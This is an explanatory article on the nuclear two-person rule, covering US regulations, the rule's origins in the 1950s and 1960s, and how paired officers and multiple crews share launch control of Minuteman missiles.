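# The Two-Person Rule and Other Human Checks on Nuclear Weapons

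## What is the two-person rule, and which failures is it meant to stop?

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present for a task, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Nuclear-armed states apply it to storing, repairing, moving and launching nuclear weapons, so that no single person below the top of the chain of command can use or sabotage one. Banks use the same principle for opening vaults. The rule is called the two-man rule in older sources and the two-person concept in American regulations.

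Practice varies a good deal between countries. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, reported that all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea, on which information is thin, claim to require two people at some point in the process. The requirement can be physical, with two simultaneous movements or two halves of a code. It can also be a second official who verifies the first one's order, or separate command chains for launchers and warheads.

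The United States has published much of its wording for the rule, which comes from two departments. In the Department of Defense, the armed services hold the weapons in the field. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration builds the weapons, takes them apart and transports them to and from the military. The Department of Defense says both departments' programmes share the aim of preventing "inadvertent or unauthorized use".

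### What the second person must be able to do

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), in force since August, gives the purpose of the rule as ensuring that "no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive". A two-person team must be in the work area whenever a dual-lock system, or another security system that safety reviewers have evaluated, is not protecting the weapon. Each member of the team must:

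- hold certification in the Human Reliability Program, which screens people for reliability and for physical and mental suitability;
- have authorised access to the area;
- have technical knowledge of the task;
- know the relevant safety and security requirements;
- be in a position to detect incorrect or unauthorised acts and take appropriate action.

Under the two-person rule, the second person must know the procedure, have a clear view of the work, and be willing to speak up. Suppose a technician attaches a test cable to the wrong connector. A colleague who does not know the procedure would not recognize the mistake, and one standing behind a partition would not see it. A colleague who sees the mistake but defers to the senior technician would not correct it.

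The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets a very similar test for the units that handle missiles and bombs. ("Surety" is the American term for safety, security and control together.) Team members must be certified, trained and designated for the particular task, and able to detect a wrong act promptly. They must also take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop it, and then report it. Under the instruction's predecessor, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), a service member who neglected that duty violated military law.

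The rules also limit who may pair with whom. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. A guard who controls entry to a protected area cannot count as the partner of somebody inside it. Nobody with access to secrets in the category Sigma 14 may join a team that could reach a weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines Sigma 14 as information on how vulnerable weapons are to a deliberate unauthorised detonation, including ways of bypassing their protections. The ban probably exists because a partner who has never learned those methods could watch every movement and fail to recognise one of them.

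The two-person rule is broken once a person alone in a protected area has had the chance to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, even if nobody touched anything. By the same logic, when three or more people are keeping watch, one of them may use a lavatory inside the area, as long as it gives no route to the weapon and the others know where that person is.

Official descriptions of the two-person rule have become more cautious. In 2013 the U.S. Air Force described the concept as making sure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act. The later Department of the Air Force text, as amended in 2022, describes it as designed to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. The later wording is probably just a more accurate description, not a retreat. The U.S. Department of Defense defines even the word "prevent" in its surety standards as minimising the possibility of an event,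 with no absolute assurance that it will not occur.

### Zone coverage and person-to-person coverage

A no-lone zone is a marked area that nobody may enter or occupy alone. The Air Force marks these zones at their internal entrances and forbids signs on the outside because passers-by could use them to locate the sensitive equipment. Someone who does not qualify for a team may enter to do a specific job only if escorted by a qualified pair, who must be able to recognise when the visitor does something wrong.

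The U.S. Department of Energy's basic form of the rule, called zone coverage, requires a team that meets the five requirements to be in the area with the weapon. The department requires a stricter form, person-to-person coverage, for some configurations, including exposed conventional high explosive, explosive with accessible detonator cables, and a weapon connected to electrical test equipment. The explosive is the main charge, which crushes the weapon's core to start the nuclear reaction, so there are fewer barriers to a mistake or malicious act at this stage.

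Under person-to-person coverage, no one may come within about six feet of the weapon alone. During work, both team members must stay within that distance, watch every operation and make sure that it is authorised and correct. Both are responsible for doing the work safely. They follow the reader-worker process, in which someone reads a step aloud, the team performs it, and someone records its completion before the next step begins. One of the two workers may read the steps only if both can move away from the weapon during the reading. Otherwise, a third person must read them.

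When work pauses and nobody is close to the weapon, the pair may step back, but they must stay where they can see anyone approach.

For conventional explosive, the strict form applies from when workers open the explosive's container until the weapon reaches a state in which only particular physical conditions or coded signals could set it off. Workers can also return to zone coverage if the explosive is in a closed container that keeps a lone person from getting at it. The close human watch therefore substitutes for engineered protections while those protections are missing or disconnected.

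### Four failures, and the ones a second person can catch

An accidental detonation is an unintended explosion after a fire, a fall or a botched repair. Engineering is the main safeguard against it. The U.S. Department of Energy calls a weapon one-point safe if a detonation starting at any single point in its high explosive has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the Duke University scholar Peter Feaver (2017) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that weapons also carry sensing devices, which inhibit detonation unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of spin, altitude change and other effects of an intended use. The second person guards against a narrower risk, mistakes made during handling. This purpose is not new. *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear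 Explosive Operations*, an older chapter of the department's regulations, was also aimed at "an accidental or an unauthorized action".

The two-person rule is best suited to preventing unauthorised use, meaning use by people who can physically fire a weapon but have no valid order to do so. An officer who wants to launch alone, or a technician who wants to disable a lock, needs a partner who will either join in or fail to notice. This makes such acts harder to organise, but it gives no protection against two people who conspire, because they satisfy every requirement of presence and skill.

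An authorised order may also rest on false information. For example, a faulty sensor could report incoming missiles, and the president could believe the report and order retaliation. The two launch officers would find the order authentic and act on it. Additional officers would do the same, since none of them would have seen the sensor data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Safety designers at the Department of the Air Force make a similar assumption about equipment, treating targeting data that arrives through national command channels as "valid upon receipt".

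Finally, a well-informed leader may still give a reckless or illegal order. The U.S. Department of Defense requires measures against deliberate arming or launching "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority", and that exception covers an order from the president. The two people in a launch crew could refuse, but the two-person rule does not call for that individual judgement. American forces train their members to refuse illegal orders, but Feaver treated it as an open question whether people down the chain of command would recognise a properly authenticated nuclear order as also being legal. Lewis and Tertrais are more pessimistic. They expect obedience in the vast majority of cases, and think that even a completely irrational order might go through during a crisis.

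The rule has this limit because it restricts the physical ability to launch weapons, not the legal or political authority to order their use. Lewis and Tertrais regard this distinction as the key to the subject. An American president has the authority to order a nuclear strike but cannot personally launch one, while a missile crew can launch but has no authority to decide to. Splitting the crew's ability between several people makes it more likely that weapons will fire only when the right person gives the order, but it adds no check on that person's judgement.

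### The other layers

The second person is one safeguard among several. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a layered approach, and U.S. Air Force doctrine treats coded locks, personnel screening and the two-person concept as separate measures. In outline, the layers are these:

- Screened people: a personnel reliability program lowers the chance that either member of a pair is unfit for the work.
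- Paired people: the partner adds a witness who can recognise a wrong act and stop it.
- Codes: an authentication code shows that an order came from someone entitled to give it, which two honest officers could not otherwise know.
- Locks: a permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon itself, keeps even a willing pair from arming it until they receive the right code.
- Central authority: reserving the decision to one office, in the United States the presidency, settles whose order the codes and crews should answer to.

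Some safeguards can substitute for others. The Department of the Air Force allows one qualified person, instead of two, to watch the door during certain maintenance at a missile launch control centre. The critical components must already have been removed from the centre, two combination locks must secure the entrance, and no one person may know both combinations.

### The always/never dilemma

Each of these safeguards makes the weapons less ready for use, and measures that improve readiness can make accidental or unauthorised use more likely. Feaver named this problem the always/never dilemma. For deterrence to work, an adversary must believe that the weapons will always be usable on a proper order, even after a devastating surprise attack. If a first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, the adversary would have a strong reason to attack early in a crisis. But the weapons must never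 work without a proper order, because a single accidental or unauthorised detonation could set off a catastrophe.

If either of two officers can fire a weapon alone, a wrongful launch can happen when just one of them goes wrong, while a valid launch fails only if both are absent. Requiring both to consent prevents a wrongful launch unless both go wrong together, but it also lets the absence of either officer block a valid launch.

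Requiring two officers can reduce the risk of an unauthorized launch by a much larger factor than it raises the risk that a real order isn't carried out. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying to fire without an order and a 1-in-100 chance of being unable to act on a real one, and that the two officers' failures are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Chance of an unauthorised launch | Chance that a valid order fails |
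|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two officers, either can fire | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two officers, both must consent | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |

Compared with a single officer, dual consent cuts the first risk a thousandfold and roughly doubles the second. That is probably a good tradeoff for a peacetime arsenal. But the figure of one in a million depends heavily on the assumption that the two officers fail independently, which they don't if they have received the same false message or talked each other into something.

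The same U.S. officials are responsible for preventing accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and for ensuring that the weapons work when their use is authorised. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires protection against both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use". The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) lists "degradation of weapon effectiveness" alongside accidents and unauthorised detonations among the things that surety must avoid.

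Governments can recover some readiness, but every method has drawbacks. According to Feaver, the United States spends enormous sums on robust communications and on training at every level of command. Giving lower commanders authority in advance would also frustrate an enemy's first strike, but it would increase the risk that someone confused in battle would use a weapon. Removing people from the launch sequence entirely has been technically possible for decades, but Feaver said that every generation of strategic leaders has understood it to be foolhardy.

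Tighter control can also undermine itself. The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, even to the point where they can't do their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to find work-arounds, which their superiors may not know about or fully understand. Feaver called this the paradox of control. He thought leaders must keep adjusting the balance as technology and threats change, and that no single balance is best. He described the history of nuclear command as a long debate over this balance, with occasional discoveries that the risk on one side was greater than anyone had understood.

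## Why did the United States adopt the rule in the 1950s and 1960s?

For about a decade after 1945, the United States had other ways of keeping one person from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bombs were stored without their nuclear cores, which a civilian agency held, and trained crews needed a long time to assemble a weapon. During the 1950s, the armed forces took possession of most of the weapons they expected to use, and new designs came fully assembled, with their cores inside. The two-person rule replaced some of the protection that the earlier arrangements had provided.

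### Civilian custody and the separate capsule

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons, meaning their possession and guarding, to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. One reason, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), was the constitutional idea that civilians directly responsible to the president should control such a force.

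The armed services soon asked for the weapons back. In November 1947 Brigadier General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the services to the commission, wrote that the services could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". General Kenneth Nichols argued the next year that the men who would use the bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. These exchanges were about readiness and competence rather than the risk of a soldier acting alone, though some supporters of civilian control feared abuse by generals.

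Civilian custody still put obstacles in that soldier's way. Stevens (2001) described the system in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, after three decades of work on weapon safety, much of it at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. The fissile material sat in a removable capsule, which the crew put into the bomb only when preparing for war, normally in the aircraft's bomb bay. At three national stockpile sites, which opened between 1949 and 1952, the military commanded and guarded the base, but a junior civil servant from the commission held the capsules as a "resident guest". To release them, the president would send an order to the commission's chairman.

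Stevens considered this separation an absolute protection against accidental or otherwise unintended nuclear detonations in peacetime. Even someone plotting a deliberate detonation would first have had to get a capsule from the custodian. The custodian's power was probably more administrative than physical, since soldiers ran everything around him. But he answered to a different agency, so a conspiracy inside one military unit would not have included him.

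The early weapons were also slow to prepare. They ran on wet batteries that lasted less than a month, and crews charged and installed them shortly before a mission. The services accepted the delay because they expected long warning of an attack.

This arrangement ended in stages. From late 1954 the government authorised storage sites that military personnel ran themselves, and the Department of Defense dates a period of split custody to 1955–1957. By then the remaining civilian custodians had little discretion. The 1956 *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense made release automatic in a "defense emergency", which any of seven regional and strategic commanders, or anyone above them, could declare. The local commander would hand the custodian a signed certificate containing a code word, which the custodian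 had also received separately from the commission. The custodian could use the word to check that the declaration came from someone entitled to make it, but he then had to give up every finished weapon at once, with no say in whether the emergency was real.

If the head of continental air defence declared an alert, a signed certificate was enough and no code word was needed. The Department of Defense had objected that sending code words with such alerts "would jeopardize the efficient functioning of established procedures". Air defence had the least time to spare, and the code word requirement was first relaxed there.

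The military gained custody of the weapons at its dispersed sites in 1958–1959, about fourteen years after the first nuclear test. The final transfers followed in 1966–1967.

### Sealed pits and ground alert

Technical changes would have ended much of the old system even if the civilians had stayed. In a sealed-pit weapon, the factory permanently encloses the fissile material inside the shell of high explosive. Designers liked this design mainly because it made better use of scarce material. Meanwhile, Sandia developed thermal batteries, which deliver power instantly once an electrical pulse heats the dry chemicals inside them and are inert until then. They needed no charging and had an unlimited shelf life. Engineers called the resulting weapons "wooden bombs" because, in principle, troops could store them with no more care than a piece of wood.

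Sealed-pit weapons began to enter the stockpile in 1957. Throughout its time in service, each one contained everything it needed to explode. According to Stevens, there was no longer a clear line between a weapon's peacetime and wartime configurations.

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had also begun to keep part of its force on ground alert, with aircraft fuelled and loaded around the clock. According to Stevens, this started about a year before the new weapons arrived. The first alert bombs still had capsules, but the capsules were already aboard the aircraft, in a mechanism that could insert them automatically in flight. The Atomic Energy Commission did not learn of the change at the time. On those aircraft, the vault and most of the delay were therefore gone before the sealed pit eliminated the capsule.

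The main safeguards against someone misusing a weapon were now a fence, some guards and the good faith of everyone the guards let through.

### The Air Force's warning about one knowledgeable person

Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, visited the laboratory in early 1957. He left worried about the sealed-pit warhead for an air-defence missile that fighter aircraft would carry. A board of officers led by Navy captain William Klee then reviewed fourteen sealed-pit projects in less than seven weeks and made eighteen recommendations. The Air Force later set up a permanent safety study group at Kirtland Air Force Base, next to Sandia.

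In January 1958 this group examined a warhead meant for the first American ballistic missiles. Stevens, then a young project engineer, gave the briefing. Sandia argued that the warhead's circuits were inert unless they received two independent electrical signals, which the missile would send only after launch. The group was not satisfied, and inserted a paragraph in its proceedings warning that anyone who knew the circuits could detonate the warhead at full yield, given "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent". It added that the same was true of every other warhead it had investigated, so physical security was the main deterrent.

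Fences and guards kept strangers out, but the people with the knowledge, tools and time to misuse a weapon were mostly technicians who were allowed to be there. A colleague in the room was better placed to stop one of them than a guard at the gate.

Stevens traced that reasoning to Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, a logistics officer in the early study group. Rawlings had concluded that hardware alone could not provide the extremely high level of safety required, and that safety reviews had to consider the discipline and behaviour of military personnel. Stevens regarded this conclusion as crucial to the two-man rule and to screening people for nuclear duty.

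Sandia's own first response was to change the hardware. Robert Peurifoy, Stevens's supervisor, had him add switches to the warhead that would close only when they sensed the motion of flight. They guarded mainly against honest mistakes by the troops who handled warheads. John Foster, later the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, once watched a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with a meter, apparently running an unauthorised circuit test. A motion switch would help in that case, as would a partner who knew that the test was not authorised.

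### Fred Iklé's memorandum

The best-known argument for tighter control came from outside the weapons laboratories, in memorandum RM-2251 by Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. Iklé visited Sandia and examined its hardware while preparing the memorandum, which he finished on 15 October 1958. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, call it a key document in the history of American nuclear safety. The Ronald Reagan Library sanitised the public version before release.

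Iklé treated accidental and unauthorised detonation as parts of one problem. He proposed sealing locks inside warheads and making wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of real use. Stevens thought the lock was perhaps the first conception of what became the permissive action link. He also credited Iklé with helping to turn the screening of people in critical jobs into a formal program.

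Iklé described his proposal for two people in a later account, which Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces. He recalled that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon. He said he had recommended coded locks and "that two people always be in charge of critical controls". According to Iklé, RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force heard of the study and ordered every recommendation carried out.

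Iklé's account is first-hand, but he gave it long after the events, and it probably simplifies what happened. The first coded locks did not reach Air Force units until 1961, and a presidential order made them national policy for weapons assigned to NATO only in 1962. LeMay could have imposed a two-person procedure much faster because it needed no new component. His backing may well explain why the procedure spread before the locks did.

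### Rare events among many handlers

The number of people and weapons involved posed a problem, even though commanders could reasonably say that their own people were trustworthy. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) noted that a statistical approach made more sense than it once had, because the stockpile had grown so large and weapons were exposed to risk so often.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 people can reach a weapon alone, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of trying to set it off. A commander of 100 of them would expect one attempt in a thousand years. Across the whole force, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10 percent each year and about 63 percent over ten years. If a partner would stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the ten-year chance that at least one gets past the partner is about 1 percent.

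Nobody knew the real rates. Stevens held that the risk of deliberate misuse could not meaningfully be expressed as a probability, because it depended on the threat. An enemy who plants or recruits a technician will pick the place where the check is weakest, and an average over the whole force will not show where that is. The arithmetic is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but it does not measure how large the danger was.

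Realtime 1960s' *Defense Department Orders Precautions*, a retelling of news from November 1962, reports that officials confirmed a sergeant had gone berserk in 1958 and threatened to fire a pistol at a nuclear bomb in a suicide attempt. His supervisors talked him out of it. He maintained special weapons, the military's name for nuclear ones, so he was the sort of insider the Air Force study group had written about that same year.

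### Sandia's studies and Schelling's article

Sandia led two joint reports by the weapons laboratories on these dangers. Carl Carlson did most of the work on the first, from February 1959. He concluded that the electrical systems of weapons and aircraft offered the best opportunities for improvement. He recommended motion-sensing switches and, where the flight was too gentle to trigger such a switch, a locked cap over the warhead's electrical connector. The laboratories took about a year to agree on the text.

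By the second report, in October 1961, the emphasis had moved to deliberate unauthorised detonation. In the interval the services had put bombs on airborne and ground alert, and missiles and air-defence weapons on alert as well, some of them with allied forces. Sandia listed several ways in which a deliberate detonation might come about:

- a crew acts on faulty local intelligence, or misjudges a nuclear accident nearby;
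- an enemy agent sabotages a weapon;
- someone with a severe mental disorder sets one off;
- allied troops seize American weapons stationed with them.

The first case can be a common-cause failure, since both members of a crew may have heard the same wrong report.

Sandia described the two-man rule as "no single individual allowed access to a weapon" and counted it among the procedures that were effective against human error. It judged the same procedures "not necessarily as effective" against deliberate acts, because an individual or a group would then want the detonation. A partner who would notice a colleague's mistake can miss a deliberate act that the colleague disguises.

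The engineers therefore wanted other barriers as well. They favoured coded switches inside the weapon that someone would operate remotely, and designs that forced a tamperer to bring special equipment. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Stevens, who finished the report, feared that the manuals were so detailed that a saboteur could use them as instructions, and he recommended cutting unnecessary detail and restricting who received them. A later ban on giving two-person duty to people who know how to defeat a weapon's protections addresses a similar risk.

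Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, asked in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) how a false alarm, an accident or an act of "mischief" could lead to war. By mischief he meant a deliberate provocation by someone inside an air force or by a third country. He assumed that screening might not keep out every "mischievous psychotic". He also admired Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, in which an American bomber general tries to commit his country to all-out war, because Bryant had made the system hard to subvert and still found a plausible way to do it.

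Schelling's main point was that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, though accidents can trigger those decisions. A stray explosion leads to war if a government fears that the other side is about to strike and that waiting would be fatal. He therefore proposed constraining decisions, above all by building forces that could survive an attack and so would not need to react within minutes. A government with such forces has time to find out what happened, and its adversary has less reason to panic.

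Schelling therefore saw some deployments differently. He conceded that bombers on airborne alert may have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but argued that a president with part of the force safely in the air is under less pressure to act on an ambiguous warning. Sandia counted the same airborne alert among the practices that had greatly increased the exposure of weapons to accidental or deliberate detonation. Both could be right, since Sandia was concerned with the chance of an explosion and Schelling with the chance that an explosion would start a war. The two-person rule reduces the first risk by removing some possible causes of an explosion, but it does not make a frightened government more likely to wait before acting.

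### The services' objections about readiness

On record, officers objected mostly to safety devices that might stop a weapon from working in war. When Sandia proposed its motion-sensing switches for the Army's Jupiter missile, an Army project officer, Captain Samuel Skemp, argued that they might interfere with the arming equipment as the warhead re-entered the atmosphere. Sandia turned the switches round so that they sensed the launch instead. The Air Force study group endorsed the switches, but the Army never accepted that they were needed.

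Some of the resistance was about pride and money. Sandia staff called the switches "goofproofers", and the Air Force told a Sandia manager that it had no "goof-off" personnel. The services also declined at first to pay for an improved cockpit control, although the old one could arm a bomb with two simple switch movements. Stevens also criticized Sandia, his own laboratory. Several of its project leaders resented the order to add the new switches, and in the mid-1950s a vice president had refused to delay a delivery so that engineers could repair a faulty safety switch.

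In 1961, Sandia's engineers answered the readiness objection. They agreed that giving up readiness was an easy way to make weapons safer, but thought that careful design could often avoid the trade-off. More safety might even "make a higher degree of readiness tenable", since keeping a weapon on alert is easier to justify if the weapon is hard to misuse. They also worried that an enemy might exploit a system of remote codes to disable much of the arsenal.

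The two-man rule avoided most of these disputes over equipment. It required more people, and a missing partner could delay work, but it added nothing to the firing circuit that might fail. That probably made it easier for the services to accept.

### When the rule became a regulation

The two-man rule was in practice before 1962, the date an Air Force script gives for it. Sandia's report of October 1961 listed it among the techniques developed "to date". The National Security Archive's introduction describes the report as recommending the rule, but the engineers described the rule as already in use.

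The earlier evidence is less direct. Rawlings's argument about personnel dates from 1957–1958, and Iklé's memorandum from October 1958. In 1959 the Strategic Air Command began fitting its bombers with a second switch, mounted away from the first, so that another crew member had to confirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb. The switch applied the two-person idea to bomb release, but it was not a general rule about access.

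In June 1960 the Department of Defense issued Directive 5030.15, which extended the Air Force's safety studies to all the services. It required "positive measures" against deliberate unauthorised arming or launching, a standard that Stevens linked to Iklé's main concern. It also required safety rules for each weapon system, which went to the president for approval. Early two-man requirements probably appeared in those rules.

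The 1962 date may reflect a later step. In November of that year the Defense Department announced a regulation requiring strict screening of people who controlled or handled nuclear weapons, and a later writer could easily have confused it with the two-man rule. The Air Force may instead have reissued an existing two-man requirement in 1962 under a new number. *Two-man rule*, an entry on the specialist reference site The President and the Bomb, still lists the rule's history as something to be added.

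The rule most likely took shape between 1958 and October 1961, with the Air Force in the lead. The date of the first written regulation and the office that issued it remain unknown.

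## How do two people share control of a missile, a submarine and a bomber?

The Air Force already applied the two-person rule widely when it designed Minuteman, the missile that makes up today's American land-based force. Minuteman put far more weapons under the control of one pair than before. Two officers in an underground launch control centre monitor ten missiles in unattended silos and can send commands to fifty. Both officers must act before any missile launches, and in normal conditions a crew in another centre must act as well.

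### From the order to the key turn

At the start of their shift, the commander and the deputy each put a personal padlock on a metal box, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study*, which describes the South Dakota missile field up to 1991. The box holds the launch keys and the sealed codes for checking an order, and neither officer can open it alone. The launch centre is a no-lone zone behind an eight-ton blast door.

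An order would arrive as an emergency action message, the short encrypted message that carries a United States nuclear order to the forces. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, puts its length at about 150 characters. They give the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. The crew would then go through roughly these steps:

1. Both officers remove their padlocks and compare the codes in the message with the sealed ones.
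2. If they agree that the order is authentic, each takes a launch key.
3. They enter the number of the strike plan and the unlock code from the message.
4. They strap themselves into their chairs, and the commander counts down.
5. On the count, both turn their keys at the same moment.

The launch switches at the South Dakota centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force feature article by Wiese, describes a later arrangement in which a key and three other switches must be turned together, which takes four hands.

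The second officer can stop the crew's launch by leaving the padlock on, disputing the codes or not turning the key. The procedure also catches mistakes, because the deputy checks and repeats each character of the code as the commander calls it out. The officers have to agree that the message is genuine, but they don't have to agree that the order is wise.

Keeping two people attentive for a whole shift is harder than getting them to turn keys. In the early years crews worked alert tours of 36 to 40 hours, spending eight to twelve hours at a time in the centre. In July 1977 the Air Force changed this to a single 24-hour shift underground. Blair (2015), a former launch officer and later a Princeton scholar of nuclear command, wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-man rule. The Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crew members, so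 it decided to let one officer nap.

To compensate for letting one officer sleep, the command took the missiles' unlock code out of the launch centre and had higher authority send it with the order. An officer awake beside a sleeping partner therefore had neither the code nor the second key. One officer may still nap, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reported that both must be awake whenever the blast door is open.

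### Two votes from five crews

When a crew turns its keys, it sends what the Air Force calls a launch vote. Five two-officer crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from two crews launch them. The second vote can also come from an airborne command post. A rogue crew therefore cannot launch the missiles alone, and the squadron can still launch them if an enemy destroys three of its five launch control centres.

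The spare crews make a valid launch very likely even when some officers refuse. Suppose each officer refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A crew votes to launch only if both officers consent, so it does so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The launch fails if no crew votes (0.19⁵, about 0.0002) or if exactly one does (5 × 0.81 × 0.19⁴, about 0.0053), and goes ahead in the remaining 99.4 percent of cases. If each officer is as likely to refuse as to comply, a crew votes only a quarter of the time, but the launch goes ahead in about 37 percent of cases.

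How the refusing officers are spread across the crews matters more than how many refuse. Four officers can block the launch if each is in a different crew, because only one complete crew is left, but six officers who make up three whole crews cannot block it, because the other two crews still vote to launch. Knight-Boyle wrote that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, but this is true only if the six make up three whole crews, which happens in just 10 of the 210 ways to choose six officers out of ten.

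| Officers who refuse, out of ten | Chance of blocking a two-vote launch, if they are scattered at random |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

Real refusals would probably not be independent. Two officers who share a small room for a day may talk each other into the same choice, and refusals that cluster within crews are less likely to block a launch. If partners always chose alike and each crew refused with probability 0.1, the launch would fail about once in 2,000 cases, compared with about once in 180 if officers decided separately.

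A doubt that spreads across the squadron has the opposite effect. Suppose each officer refuses with probability 0.05 in nine cases out of ten, and with probability 0.55 in the tenth because something about the order is strange. The average probability of refusal is still 0.1, but the launch now fails about 7 percent of the time.

Engineers knew of this problem before the first Minuteman went on alert. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) warned that calculations usually assume events are independent, which is not appropriate for people in similar environments. It had no systematic data, but noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. The same caution applies to estimates of the chance that two crews would launch without an order.

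### The timer and the veto

The squadron also needs a way to launch if an attack leaves only one centre working. According to Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, a single crew's vote starts a timer that runs for at least 30 minutes. When it expires, the whole squadron launches unless a surviving crew at one of the other four centres has vetoed the vote. Blair writes that newer equipment removed only the crews' ability to set the timer, correcting Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, which had said that the equipment eliminated the timer itself.

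Air Force descriptions tend to leave out the timer. Wiese quotes an officer in charge of codes who says "One crew can't launch by themselves", and the National Park Service's historical study also treats the second vote as essential. Blair's account is probably more complete, because the original Minuteman design already let a lone surviving centre launch the squadron after a six-hour delay. In peacetime the difference matters little as long as the other crews notice the vote, since they have half an hour to cancel it.

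Because of the timer, an officer who wants to stop a launch can't rely on simply refusing to take part. If one officer in each of four crews refuses, the launch doesn't get its second vote, but the fifth crew's vote still takes effect when the timer runs out unless somebody vetoes it. Without a veto, all five crews must withhold their votes to prevent a launch. If each officer refuses with a probability of 0.1, the missiles then launch in 99.98 percent of cases, and if the probability is 0.5, they launch in about 76 percent.

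A veto is not final either, since it can stop one crew from launching but not two. Minuteman's designers saw that an enemy agent in one centre could block the whole squadron by sending the inhibit command, so they let a second launch command start the countdown regardless. Wiese reports that several centres together can still override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

A squadron's missiles can still be launched if none of its crews is working. Crews send the missiles a routine signal every six hours, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. Another centre in the squadron can reply for a silent one, but if no reply comes within ten minutes of the prompt, the missiles begin to listen for signals from a command aircraft. They do not launch on their own, because people elsewhere must still send a valid code.

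### The 1961 review of Minuteman

Minuteman nearly entered service with fewer of these protections. John Rubel, a senior research official in the Department of Defense, signed a memorandum about the missile on 2 November 1960. The Air Force filed it behind a December note headed "Minuteman Operational Characteristics of Concern to DOD". In April 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, wrote to the Air Force about Minuteman's flexibility. That summer the Air Force appointed a committee to examine the design, led by James Fletcher, an aerospace executive. Rubel was not a member. His memorandum probably helped to start the inquiry, though the file does not show how large a part he played.

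The planned force of 600 missiles could be launched only in blocks of 50. The committee wanted commanders to be able to launch one missile or a few, mainly because a smaller strike might keep a war from escalating to an all-out exchange. The Strategic Air Command used two people for almost any nuclear task as a "rule of thumb", and the committee accepted that this might be enough in most cases. But it thought more than two people were needed for safety when 50 missiles could be launched at once. It admitted that nobody knew how likely groups of people were to collude.

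The committee worried about the officers. The Air Force was asking responsible professionals to wait underground to turn a switch, a job in which success meant that nothing happened. The committee suspected that some would see the posting as bad for their careers, and said that little was known about how people behave when confined like this for long periods.

The committee considered posting one or more people in a hardened room beside every silo. They would keep the power to the missile's igniter and the silo door switched off until they had confirmed an order for themselves. The Air Force's missile office objected that this would double the operating cost over five years. It also argued that engineers would grow careless about the rest of the system if they could count on a person at the silo. The committee did not find this second argument convincing.

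As a compromise, the committee chose a separate "launch enable" system that would keep each missile disabled until someone enabled it over a different communications network. An electrical fault in the main network could then no longer launch a missile by itself. The system gave less protection against a disloyal crew, because the enabling switches would be in the existing launch centres, in the same room as the launch controls. The committee listed this among the remaining problems.

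Another recommendation was a simple wall between the two officers, to block their view of each other during a launch and prevent coercion. The two-person rule normally requires each partner to watch the other, because someone repairing a warhead, for example, might tamper with it unseen. During a launch, however, an officer deciding whether to turn a key might give in to a partner's gestures or threats. Both officers carried revolvers, officially for use against intruders.

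The inhibit command also needed fixing. If one crew ordered a launch and another inhibited it, the missiles stayed primed, and one more launch order from a different centre would fire them. Some crews might not know the missiles were primed. The committee expected officers to be "quite trigger happy" by then, and recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay and that every centre have an indicator showing when they were primed.

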